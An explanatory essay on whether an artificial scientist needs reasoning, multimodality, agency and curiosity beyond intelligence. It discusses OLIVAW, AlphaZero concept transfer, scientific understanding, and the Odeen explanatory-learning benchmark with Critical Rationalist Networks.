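# What an artificial scientist would need beyond intelligence: reasoning, multimodality, agency and curiosity

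## What is an artificial scientist, and why might intelligence not be enough?

An artificial scientist is a machine that produces original research on its own and communicates it, so that human knowledge grows. The National Academies' workshop proceedings, *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2024), trace the idea to Herbert Simon, who argued in 1973 that scientific discovery has a logic. If so, a computer might be able to follow it. King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that a laboratory robot called Adam was the first machine to make new discoveries through cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony AI has since set researchers the Nobel Turing Challenge, which is to build AI systems that make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050. King thinks progress towards this goal is ahead of schedule.

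Many AI systems help with research but don't meet the definition of an artificial scientist. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses the word "co-scientist" for a system that does part of the work while people keep at least one of four jobs: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, running the experiment or interpreting the results. A machine that did everything except specify the problem would therefore still be a co-scientist.

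Communication matters as much as autonomy. The physicist Mario Krenn told the National Academies workshop about a survey of more than 50 computational scientists that his group published in 2022. The scientists gave many examples of AI as a source of ideas and as a "computational microscope" for experiments that nobody could do in the real world. The group also looked for an "agent of understanding", an AI that reaches a new understanding by itself and passes it on to people, but found none.

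Researchers disagree about what was missing. Some expect that enough intelligence will make up for it, some think a machine needs a body first, and others think science requires abilities that intelligence does not include.

### Models, agents and benchmarks

Most current attempts to build an artificial scientist use language models. A language model is a neural network, a web of simple connected units, that developers train to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this training. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its connections whenever the network makes a mistake. In post-training, developers reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem. Many models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer,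 which helps with problems that break into parts.

A language model on its own answers a prompt and stops. An agent is a language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a program or searching the web, reads the result and chooses again. The scaffold is the program around the model that prompts it, runs its tools and returns the results. Some papers, including *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), call part of this program the harness. The user usually supplies the goal, though the agent may choose every step towards it.

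Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score means little without the chance level, the score that guessing would earn. If each question has five possible answers, the chance level is 20%. On a test of 100 such questions, luck typically moves the score by about four points either way, so a result of 24% is not evidence of ability. Scores can mislead even more when one answer is much more common than the others. If the right answer is "no" nine times in ten, a program that always answers "no" scores 90%. Benchmark questions can also leak into the training data, in which case the score partly measures memory.

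Results in this field go out of date quickly. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that most experts agreed AI could not carry out projects of several days independently or solve mathematics and science problems that require novel insight. By December 2026, neither limit held. Agents, alone or in large teams, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. King says that machines can automate the individual components of science, and that the remaining problem is joining learning, logic, simulation, experimental design and robotics in one system. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, surveys achievements from mathematics to the social sciences and still finds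 important technical, epistemic and institutional limits.

### The argument that intelligence is not enough

The argument, which has five steps, took shape after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, when machine intelligence had suddenly become cheap and easy to get but scientific progress had not become automatic.

1. Scientists turn skill into symbols. Their work leaves behind symbolic knowledge: words, formulas, proofs and code that others can learn, check and correct.
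2. This shared store saves labour. An explanation lets someone who understands it predict cases they have never observed, without making the discovery again from scratch.
3. A machine can be highly skilled and add nothing to the store. One program taught itself the board game Othello to a world-class level and could not tell anyone what it had learned.
4. The goal should therefore be the capacity for discovery, meaning the capacity to add to the store. Raw skill is the wrong target.
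5. That capacity takes reasoning and multimodality, the ability to interpret several kinds of signal, such as text, images and instrument readings. It also takes agency, the capacity to make decisions autonomously, such as which experiment to run next, and curiosity, the drive to explore what is unknown, which in science includes posing questions.

Of the four requirements, only agency and curiosity are strictly beyond intelligence. Reasoning and multimodality are parts of intelligence, but the language models of 2023 were criticized for having too little of either.

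Whether intelligence is enough depends on what the word means. The argument uses it for the ability that ChatGPT made commercially available, roughly competence at tasks that someone else sets. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, collect five definitions, including a wider one from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In that sense, a machine that could achieve the goal of making discoveries would count as intelligent, with whatever agency and curiosity the job requires, so intelligence would be enough. François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills. A brilliant learner that never asks a question could meet that definition, so the argument would still hold. Ma and Narayanan lean the same way, allowing that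 an algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent and classing the autonomous invention of new goals as a human property.

So part of the disagreement is about terminology. The rest is the empirical question of whether training a model to do well at set tasks also makes it good at choosing experiments and questions, or whether those abilities need separate work.

The premise that science consists of adding to a store of symbols is also open to doubt. Scientists never write down much of what makes a laboratory run, or most of their failures. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* lists the lack of both in training data as one of four obstacles to autonomous discovery. The others are a habit of picking problems by what is easy to measure, a loss of variety when developers train models towards people's preferences, and invalid benchmarks. If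 that is right, a machine that had learned everything in the store would still lack something that working scientists have. A weaker form of the premise survives, because writing a result down is how it reaches people who weren't there.

### Intelligence first, or a body first

Demis Hassabis pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010 with a two-step plan: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." He repeated it to a Stanford audience in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published. Hassabis used "solve intelligence" to mean building artificial general intelligence, a system able to learn almost anything, and "everything else" to mean above all the big questions of science. OpenAI's decision to disband its robotics team, which became public in 2021, suggested a similar priority.

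The best evidence for this view is DeepMind's history, in which general methods carried over from games to biology. The company's researchers began with a program that played the video game Pong from the 20,000 pixels on the screen, and for months it could not win a point. Learning methods from that work led to AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Ideas from AlphaGo then went into AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. DeepMind gave away about 200 million predicted structures, and Hassabis says some three million researchers use them.

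But people contributed a good deal to AlphaFold that the slogan leaves out. Hassabis had been considering protein folding since university. The problem already had a clear objective and about 150,000 known structures, which had taken 50 years of laboratory work to produce. Hassabis also describes the purpose of the plan as building tools for the best human experts, and a plan with that purpose can succeed completely without any machine becoming a scientist. AlphaFold does not test the stronger claim that a sufficiently intelligent system would also come up with the questions.

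Others hold the opposite view, that a machine without a body cannot understand what it is talking about. An article in The Conversation argued that this applies to GPT-3 and ChatGPT because the meaning of a word depends on people's abilities to act, perceive and feel, and a program that predicts the next word has nothing it needs to do in the world. Akila Kadambi and colleagues, in a *Neuron* paper summarised by UCLA Health, would add that a machine also needs an inner sense of the body's own states, such as fatigue or uncertainty.

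Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) give a more careful version of this view in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, which focuses on the order of learning. A child first learns a model of the world by acting in it, then builds language on that model. AI developers mostly do the reverse, starting with a system that learned from text and adding images and actions. A robot asked to pass a fragile cup carefully needs to know where the cup is, how to grip it and what happens if it falls, and text alone may not teach it that. The paper also cites brain studies in which circuits that track an animal's position in a maze show similar activity when a rat follows the pitch of a sound, or when a person compares fictional characters by competence and popularity. This is good evidence that animal brains reuse circuits for movement in abstract thought, but it doesn't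 settle whether a machine could develop abstract thought another way.

Language models are already evidence against the strongest version of "body first". Hassabis says the one real scientific surprise of the past 15 years was that a system could learn language from the internet without acting in the world through a robot or a simulation. He suspects that language carries more grounding, the connection between symbols and the things in the world they stand for, than linguists assumed, and that models gain a little more when human testers approve or reject their answers. Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence needs grounding but can get it without a body. An agent learns about cause and effect by acting in an environment with consistent rules and seeing what changes, and that environment can be digital. They concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition.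 This matters more for an artificial scientist in chemistry, where something has to handle the flask, than in mathematics, where the objects of study can exist entirely inside a computer.

In the argument from the shared store, unlike in these two positions, intelligence and bodies are both means to an end. An artificial scientist has to interpret signals and decide on experiments, and a robot body is one way to equip it to do so.

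### Other lists of requirements

In *The Artificial Scientist*, Bennett and Maruyama (2021) start from the Royal Society's motto, *nullius in verba* ("take nobody's word for it"), and work out what a machine would need to establish truth as a scientist does, by experiment rather than testimony. In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, Duraisamy (2025) describes three gaps in current systems. The abstraction gap is between statistical patterns and the concepts scientists think with, such as conservation laws. The reasoning gap is between noticing that two things go together and knowing what would happen if one changed. The reality gap is between computation and the experiments that decide what is true.

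| Requirement | Bennett and Maruyama | Duraisamy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Induction, deduction, causal reasoning, and abduction (conjecturing what might explain the facts) | Reasoning about causes and about situations that never occurred |
| Multimodality | No separate entry | Models that connect measurements, events and theory |
| Agency | Designing and planning experiments, with some means of acting on the environment | A continuous loop between hypotheses and experiments |
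| Curiosity | A way to judge which hypotheses are plausible and worth the cost of a test | A constant search for gaps and novelty, with people giving direction |

The overlap is large and extends to other experts. At the National Academies workshop, Krenn named curiosity as something AI would need, and the computer scientist Yolanda Gil named initiative. It is unclear how much this agreement proves, because these lists come largely from reflection on how human scientists work, and a machine might not need everything that people do.

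Accounts of an artificial scientist differ on curiosity. Bennett and Maruyama do not require the machine to have any drive to investigate. They reason that a machine cannot determine from facts alone what it ought to investigate, so its builders must give it a standard for choosing. It can then choose by calculating plausibility, benefit, cost and risk. They also say that a scientist must be able to explain its hypotheses in terms that its audience understands and values.

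Duraisamy doubts that an artificial scientist could ever work without people, and would make human judgement a permanent part of the design. A failed chemical synthesis may mean a badly calibrated instrument, an error in the model or a reaction that cannot happen, and the machine has to tell which. If Duraisamy is right, a fully autonomous artificial scientist is impossible, and the best available machine is a very good co-scientist. But the example does not fully support that conclusion, because human chemists face the same ambiguity and deal with it by checking the instrument and running the reaction again, which a machine with access to the laboratory could also do. Duraisamy also appeals to Kurt Gödel's proof that certain formal systems contain truths they cannot prove. That is a reason for a machine to consult the world as well as its own deductions, but it does not show that a person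 has to be involved.

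## Why is solving a problem not the same as adding to scientific knowledge?

A solution deals with one case, while scientific knowledge helps people with cases nobody has met yet. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (Norelli, 2023), the PhD thesis behind the argument that intelligence is not enough, illustrates the difference with OLIVAW, the Othello program mentioned above.

### A program that mastered Othello

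Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, they flip the trapped discs to their own colour. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. A game lasts about 60 moves, with around ten legal moves at each turn.

OLIVAW follows the design of AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program that learned without studying any human games. OLIVAW's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, with higher numbers for moves that look better, and a value between −1 (certain defeat) and +1 (certain victory). The network plays rather weakly on its own, so the program also explores a few hundred promising continuations from the current position and uses the results to improve both estimates.

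The improved estimates then become training data for the network, in a repeating cycle:

1. The program plays about 2,500 games against itself. At the start of the whole process, the network's weights (the strengths of its connections) are random.
2. It stores positions from these games, along with the move probabilities from the search and either the final result or the search's estimate of the value.
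3. A training algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to the stored figures.
4. The new network plays 40 games against the old one, and replaces it if it wins significantly more often.

In step 3, the algorithm minimises (ω − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖². The first term is the squared gap between the network's value v and the stored value ω. The second penalises the network when its move probabilities p differ from the search's probabilities π. The last term keeps the weights θ small, which makes the network less likely to memorise its examples.

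The full run took 30 days and about 50,000 games on a free Google cloud service, with 19 people lending their accounts. AlphaGo Zero had needed 4.9 million games.

In November 2018 OLIVAW played the Italian champion, Alessandro Di Mattei, and lost the series after two draws. It had given up winning positions in the last few moves. To save computing time, the program had stopped many practice games once one side seemed sure to lose, so Norelli had it play all later games to the end. A week after the first series, a newer version beat Di Mattei 4–0. In January 2019 OLIVAW lost 2–1 to Michele Borassi, a former world champion. In the deciding game, Borassi spent more than a third of the available time on move 43, a counter-intuitive move and the only one that avoided defeat. OLIVAW's evaluation of its own position fell sharply at that point.

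That fall is all the program provides about move 43. A player who wants to know why the move works gets a number that applies only to that position, and has to run the program again for the next one. Norelli concludes that OLIVAW's knowledge "remains trapped in the weights of its neural network", and that AlphaGo likewise cannot write a book on Go that would help people improve.

A person can sometimes work out a principle from the program's behaviour. Norelli plotted where on the board the crucial moves fell, and found that early versions of OLIVAW gave great weight to the corners, as human beginners do, while later versions gave more weight to the centre. A reader can use that observation in games that OLIVAW never played. But Norelli, not OLIVAW, identified the pattern and put it into words.

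### What people have learned from such programs

People can still learn from programs of this kind. Top Othello players already train with conventional programs that also output only an evaluation, and Go provides a much larger test of this.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) rated more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, the superhuman Go program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's top choice. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a player who always matched the program would score 100.

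The average quality of players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other superhuman programs were released in 2017. Players also became more inventive. The researchers defined a novel move as the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games. Before 2016, novel moves were on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6, which closed most of the gap.

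Two results suggest that players did not simply memorise the programs' moves. When Shin and colleagues excluded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and players are unlikely to have memorised the right replies there, because 99% of games have departed from every earlier game by move 21.

A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that AI caused the change. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, summarises better evidence from an earlier natural experiment in Go. Korean professionals doing military service had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

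Access to the AI's analysis also mattered. The essayist Karlsson points out that players began to improve about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, when the open-source program Leela Zero came out. AlphaGo's published games had shown people its moves, but with Leela Zero they could try any position and examine the continuations it searched. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), which analysed 1.3 million moves, likewise found that players learned once they could observe the AI's reasoning process as well as its actions. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found the largest gains early in the game, where uncertainty is highest.

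People generalised from the examples and evaluations the programs supplied, but recovered only part of the skill. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had a rating above 3,900 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, a gap at which a person would lose almost every game.

Researchers have also tried to get knowledge out of a network more directly. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero, a self-taught successor of AlphaGo Zero, uses and people do not. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, the pattern of numbers its units produce for a given position. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered,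 and searched for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, along which the chosen line always scored at least as high as the rejected one. In symbols, they minimised ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity on the chosen and rejected lines.

Many such directions are useless or already familiar to people. The researchers therefore kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero using example positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could account for them just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

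Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | New puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
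| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2. The study had four participants and no comparison group, so it is only a proof of concept. Some of the gain may have come from expecting strange answers rather than learning particular ideas, though grandmasters look for strange moves anyway.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king's position so much that White could later come out ahead by sacrificing the queen, which would lose without that weakness.

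People wrote that explanation, which is what Norelli says is missing. The extraction method produces puzzles and solutions with no written description, and Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions may not capture the full depth of the concepts. The study shows that superhuman knowledge can be taught, but not that a machine can teach it, because people designed the search for concepts, filtered the results and ran the lessons.

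The parts of a network most responsible for its skill may also be the hardest to translate into human concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that researchers can read many human concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it trained without human games. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy from the deeper layers that drive its strong play.

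### Understanding without exact calculation

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment, the products of every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. The oracle would revolutionise science and technology, but they think scientists would still be dissatisfied, because scientists would want to understand how it reached its predictions.

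The oracle's user would lack understanding as the philosopher Henk de Regt defined it, first with Dennis Dieks in 2005 and then in a 2017 book. By this definition, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory of it whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can tell that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. The oracle's user would have to ask what would happen in the container, and ask again if anything about it changed.

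The grandmasters' final puzzles come close to a test of this kind, because the grandmasters had to apply an idea to unfamiliar positions without help from AlphaZero's search. By the same standard, an OLIVAW user who can only look up values has understood nothing about Othello, however accurate the values are.

Krenn's research group used de Regt's criterion to design Theseus, an algorithm it introduced in 2021. The group's earlier programs had found experiments in quantum optics (the physics of individual particles of light) that no human had thought of, but working out why a design succeeded usually took weeks. Theseus represents an experiment as a graph, a diagram of points joined by lines, and removes whatever the design does not need. Physicists can usually understand the simplified design immediately.

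In one case, the group used Theseus to find a way to produce heralded entanglement between particles with two possible states. In heralded entanglement, a separate signal shows that the particles have become linked quantum mechanically. The physicists saw from the graph why the solution worked and were able to extend it to particles with more states. This meets de Regt's criterion well, because they applied the insight to a case they had not given the program.

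It is much less clear that the method works everywhere. Krenn and two colleagues also used AI to design detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding stars and black holes produce. The system found more than a dozen designs that should be more sensitive than existing detectors. After half a year of analysis, the team could confirm the calculations but could not understand the overall idea.

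These designs fall between OLIVAW's weights and a full explanation. A diagram of a detector is symbolic knowledge that physicists can check, modify and perhaps build from, so the machine has added something to shared knowledge. But it has not added an explanation that would help someone design the next detector. Computer-checked proofs that mathematicians struggle to understand raise the same difficulty. It seems better to treat contributions to knowledge as a matter of degree than to deny that an unexplained result contributes anything.

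### The objection from copied weights

According to Norelli, science stores skill so that other people don't have to rediscover it. A file of network weights appears to do this even though it contains no explanation. Anyone who copies OLIVAW's weights gets a world-class Othello player without repeating its 50,000 training games.

Skill can even pass between networks with different weights without being put into words. Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts to a weaker version of it by training that version to match AlphaZero's moves on a small set of positions. After 50 passes through the set, the weaker version did as well on new examples of a concept as AlphaZero would have after 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of ordinary self-play training.

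Symbols let people do things with knowledge that a copied file of weights does not. Norelli's definition also supports a correct but narrower answer, since it refers to benefits for other humans, who cannot load the weights into their heads. This answer is narrower because a person can still run the program and benefit from its moves.

Readers can criticize a written claim by pointing to what is wrong with it. If a book on Othello recommends a bad move, an opponent can quote the sentence and give a counterexample. Someone who disagrees with OLIVAW's value for a position can show that it is wrong, as Borassi did by winning, but cannot find the mistaken assumption behind it.

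Symbols also let people correct one part of a body of knowledge without changing the rest. An error in a textbook, for example, might be fixed by adding a paragraph. When OLIVAW kept losing endgames from winning positions, nobody could find the faulty rule in its weights and remove it. People examined the games, described the fault in words and changed the training procedure, and the program then had to play thousands more games.

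Finally, people can combine written results from different sources. *Automating science* (2026), an essay on what automation would mean for research, gives the example of Newton's mechanics. Modern textbooks present it in a different notation, which makes it easier to connect with other theories that use the same mathematics. By contrast, someone who has the weights of both OLIVAW and AlphaZero has two game-playing programs but no theory of what Othello and chess have in common.

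The difference is not absolute, since developers can train a copied network on examples of its mistakes, and the chess study isolated individual concepts inside a network. But retraining can disturb unrelated skills, and extracting concepts took a lot of work and produced little. If developers could inspect and edit networks as precisely as they edit text, this reply would be much weaker, because the weights would then do the job that symbols do now.

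### The objection from skills that nobody writes down

Philosophers call the unwritten skills that keep a laboratory running "tacit knowledge." *Automating science* argues that nobody can learn chemistry from books alone. A student has to touch, smell and mix the chemicals, and then work as an apprentice to an experienced chemist. The essay argues that if every chemist died, the books would become unintelligible, like ancient documents in scripts nobody can read.

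If this is right, OLIVAW is less unusual than it looked. An expert chemist may also be unable to say how they know a reaction is going wrong. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero partly by studying good examples of an idea that no one could fully describe.

Still, the example of the dead chemists shows that symbols are insufficient, not that they are unnecessary. Readers who have the skill to interpret a text can use a result from a chemist they will never meet, whereas an apprenticeship teaches only the people present. Another laboratory can also repeat a written procedure and report that it fails, but it cannot easily test a colleague's tacit feel for the apparatus.

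The objection does require changing Norelli's picture of science as a growing pile of symbolic sequences. The pile is useful only if a community can read it, and sustaining that community is part of science. *Automating science* calls this work maintenance, which consists of training new scientists and re-examining old knowledge in light of new evidence. A machine that published good papers but could not learn a field's unwritten practices would therefore be a limited scientist, and so would one that knew those practices but could not help others learn them.

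### The objection from knowledge that people cannot follow

Even if knowledge has to take a form that others can criticise and combine, those others might not be human. Ted Chiang imagined this in "Catching Crumbs from the Table", a one-page story that *Nature* published in 2000. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal, 25 years after humans last submitted original research. "Metahumans" with vastly superior minds now make the discoveries and share them through digital neural transfer, which ordinary people cannot use. Journals print second-hand accounts in human language, but even brilliant people find these accounts puzzling. Some human scientists have given up, while others spend their careers interpreting the metahumans' work.

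Norelli, who quotes the story at the start of the thesis, replies that science is the art of explaining nature to humans, and that "there is no science beyond our language". As stated, this reply settles the question only by how it defines science. The metahumans' discoveries lead to real benefits in the story, and refusing to call their work science would not make it less true or useful.

In *Science Needs Scientists*, the physicist Iulia Georgescu gives a more substantial reason for keeping people involved. She draws on de Regt's view that whether a theory is intelligible depends on the skills of the scientists who use it. People acquire those skills by doing research, so a society that handed all its research to machines would gradually lose the ability to understand the results. This is a good reason for humans to keep doing science if they want to understand the world, but it doesn't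 show that only humans can understand it. A reader of the essay asked why another layer of AI could not put the discoveries to fruitful use, and de Regt's criterion doesn't rule this out. Krenn and Champion think the criterion applies to machines in principle.

Intelligibility also matters in practice, because people who cannot follow a result have to trust the machine that produced it and are badly placed to notice what it missed. Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain its own discoveries, or those of other systems, at a level people can follow. They doubt that examining a network's internal workings is the best way to learn from it, since people learn from colleagues by asking questions, without inspecting their neurons. The teacher would answer questions, draw diagrams, find simpler cases and set exercises to check whether its students had understood. When they wrote,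 Krenn and Champion had seen no practical effort to build an AI for this purpose.

A teacher might not always succeed, because some results may have no explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. The gravitational-wave detectors could be an example. Chiang's story ends more hopefully, with a reminder that people no smarter than its readers invented the technology that made metahumans possible.

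Human language can also grow to fit new discoveries, as Norelli stresses. Schut and colleagues note in their chess study that describing a new concept in existing words makes it resemble an old one, so a truly new concept may need a new word. That word would be useful only to people who had some way to learn its meaning.

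## How can a machine learn the language in which explanations are written?

People learn what words mean partly by comparing them with the things they describe. A baby who is told "this soap stings" cannot use the message to avoid the soap, and learns to understand such messages only gradually. *Explanatory Learning* (Norelli, Mariani and colleagues, 2022) poses a similar problem for machines. Its example is a science book written in unreadable hieroglyphics, with observations beside each explanation. By comparing enough explanations with their observations, a reader could work out the script and then use it to explain something new.

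Norelli calls this the keystone of the thesis, because OLIVAW could discover things about Othello but not explain them. He claims that an artificial scientist can emerge only when a machine can interpret symbols without relying on an interpreter that people wrote for it.

### Phenomena, languages and interpreters

Explanatory Learning starts from a universe U, the set of everything that someone might observe. A phenomenon P is a subset of U. When Galileo studied Jupiter, for example, the universe was every possible sketch of the sky around the planet, and the phenomenon was the set of sketches that the real sky could produce.

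A language consists of a collection of short strings of symbols and an interpreter, I. The interpreter takes an observation x and a string e, and outputs 1 if the observation fits the string and 0 if it doesn't. A string e explains the phenomenon P if

I(x, e) = 1 for every x in P, and I(x, e) = 0 for every other x in U.

This covers every x in the universe, so an explanation has to be right about observations that nobody has made yet.

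Galileo's explanation was that four "wandering stars" circle Jupiter. A sketch with only three dots beside the planet still fits, because the fourth moon may be hidden behind Jupiter or behind another moon. An interpreter that matched the word "four" to the number of dots would get this case wrong.

Norelli and colleagues distinguish two tasks. In the communication problem, the learner receives an explanation of a new phenomenon in a language it cannot read. It also has explanations of other phenomena in the same language, each with observations labelled as belonging to the phenomenon or not. It must build an approximate interpreter from these examples and use it to predict which observations fit the new explanation.

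In the scientist problem, the learner has the same collection of explained phenomena and a few labelled observations of the new phenomenon, and must find its explanation. The language is guaranteed to contain one. The observations are also guaranteed to be representative, meaning that any explanation that differs in meaning from the correct one gets at least one observation wrong.

Older approaches to the scientist problem leave interpretation to people. In program synthesis, a computer searches for a program that reproduces the given examples and runs it with an interpreter that programmers wrote. In inductive logic programming, people must also first translate the observations into logical formulas. Norelli and colleagues object that the resulting symbols make sense only to the people who designed the interpreter.

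Language models have since taken over some of that human work. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) describes a system in which a language model translates written descriptions into facts for a logic solver, which looks for a rule that accounts for them. The combination beat the other methods in the study, including one that used only natural language. The solver still follows fixed rules of logic that people wrote.

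### Zendo and Odeen

Norelli and colleagues based their test on Zendo, a board game by Kory Heath. According to Looney Labs' *How to Play Zendo* (2012), one player, the Master, invents a secret rule about arrangements of coloured pyramids, such as "contains one or more green pieces". The Master puts a white stone beside each arrangement that fits the rule and a black stone beside each that doesn't. The rule may refer only to the arrangement itself, not to other arrangements, the players or the order in which someone placed the pieces. The Master therefore acts as an interpreter, judging one observation at a time.

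Zendo rewards explanation more than prediction. A player who correctly predicts the colour of a stone earns only the right to guess the rule. To win, the player has to state the rule, and the Master then tries to build an arrangement that refutes it.

The researchers' simplified version, Odeen, uses rows of six places. Each place is empty or holds a red or blue piece, which can be a block, a pyramid pointing up or a pyramid pointing down. With seven options for each place, there are 7⁶ = 117,649 possible structures. A small grammar generates 24,794 rules. Some count pieces ("at most 1 blue pyramid pointing up"), some describe how pieces relate ("zero blue touching red pyramid"), and some join two counts with "and" or "or".

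The test has 1,132 games, and none of their rules means the same as a rule from training. In Zendo, players build their own arrangements, but an Odeen player gets only 32 labelled structures. Ten of these come from pairs of similar structures with different labels, a comparison that human Zendo players often make. The researchers chose the other 22 to rule out every remaining alternative.

A game with five labelled structures shows how the reasoning works. In the table, A is a red pyramid pointing up, V is a red pyramid pointing down and B is a red block. Lower-case letters are the same pieces in blue, and dots are empty places. Pieces touch if they are in neighbouring places.

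| Structure | Fits the secret rule? |
|---|---|
| `.A.b..` | Yes |
| `.Ab...` | No |
| `.Bb...` | Yes |
| `.aV...` | No |
| `.ab...` | Yes |

`.A.b..` and `.Ab...` contain the same pieces but have different labels, so a rule that only counts pieces cannot be right. The red pyramid and the blue block touch only in `.Ab...`, so the secret rule may forbid certain pieces from touching. It cannot be "no blue piece touches a red piece", because `.Bb...` follows the secret rule even though a blue block touches a red block there. It cannot be "no blue block touches a red pyramid" either, because `.aV...` breaks the secret rule without containing any blocks. "No blue piece touches a pyramid" accounts for these four structures but fails on `.ab...`, which follows the secret rule even though a blue block touches a blue pyramid.

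"No blue piece touches a red pyramid" fits all five. No other rule about counting or touching does, apart from rewordings such as "no red pyramid touches a blue piece". A player who has found the rule can label structures that were not in the table. For example, `bB.V.a` follows the rule and `..VaB.` breaks it.

Norelli and colleagues have each system label 1,176 new structures per game rather than state the rule, because a rule can have many correct wordings. They score the labels in two ways. Labelling accuracy is the share of labels that are correct. For rule recovery, they compare the system's labels with those that each of the 24,794 rules would give, and count the game as solved only if the true rule is the closest match. If two rules agree on 99% of structures, a system that follows the wrong one has 99% labelling accuracy but has not recovered the rule.

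### Critical Rationalist Networks

The researchers' own system is a Critical Rationalist Network (CRN), named after Karl Popper's philosophy, in which knowledge grows when people propose conjectures and then criticise them using evidence. A CRN consists of two transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. In the main experiment, both learned from 1,438 rules, each with 1,000 labelled structures.

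One network, the conjecture generator, takes a set of labelled structures and outputs a rule in words. The other, the interpreter, takes a rule and a single structure and outputs a label. At the start of training, words such as "red" and "touching" are arbitrary symbols to both networks. A trained CRN plays a new game in four steps:

1. The generator proposes 300 rules that might account for the 32 labelled structures.
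2. The interpreter labels the 32 structures according to each proposed rule.
3. The system keeps the rule whose labels are most often correct.
4. The interpreter uses that rule to label the new structures.

The system keeps or rejects each conjecture as a whole. Ordinary training instead adjusts a network's weights slightly after each batch of examples, so it never keeps or rejects a single claim. Here Norelli and colleagues follow the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that criticism works only if people cannot keep adjusting a conjecture to fit.

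Two end-to-end networks of similar size served as baselines for the CRN. Both go directly from the 32 examples and a new structure to a label, and one also learns to write the rule.

| System | Rule recovery | Labelling accuracy | Written rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Rationalist Network | 77.7% | 98.0% | 73.7% |
| End-to-end, labels and text | 22.5% | 90.5% | 3.5% |
| End-to-end, labels only | 15.6% | 89.8% | Writes no rule |

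The CRN recovered the rule in 880 of the 1,132 games. It also did better than the other two networks on unfamiliar combinations of words. The researchers had removed every rule containing "exactly two" from the training data, but kept rules containing "exactly one" and "at least two". Of the 72 test rules with "exactly two", the CRN recovered 40%, the network that writes text 4% and the labels-only network none.

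A stricter version of the CRN accepts a rule only if it fits all 32 examples, and otherwise returns "unknown". It recovered 861 rules and returned "unknown" in the other 271 games, so it never returned a wrong rule. This result depends on an accurate interpreter and on a guarantee that only one rule fits the examples, which working scientists don't have.

### Good predictions without the right explanation

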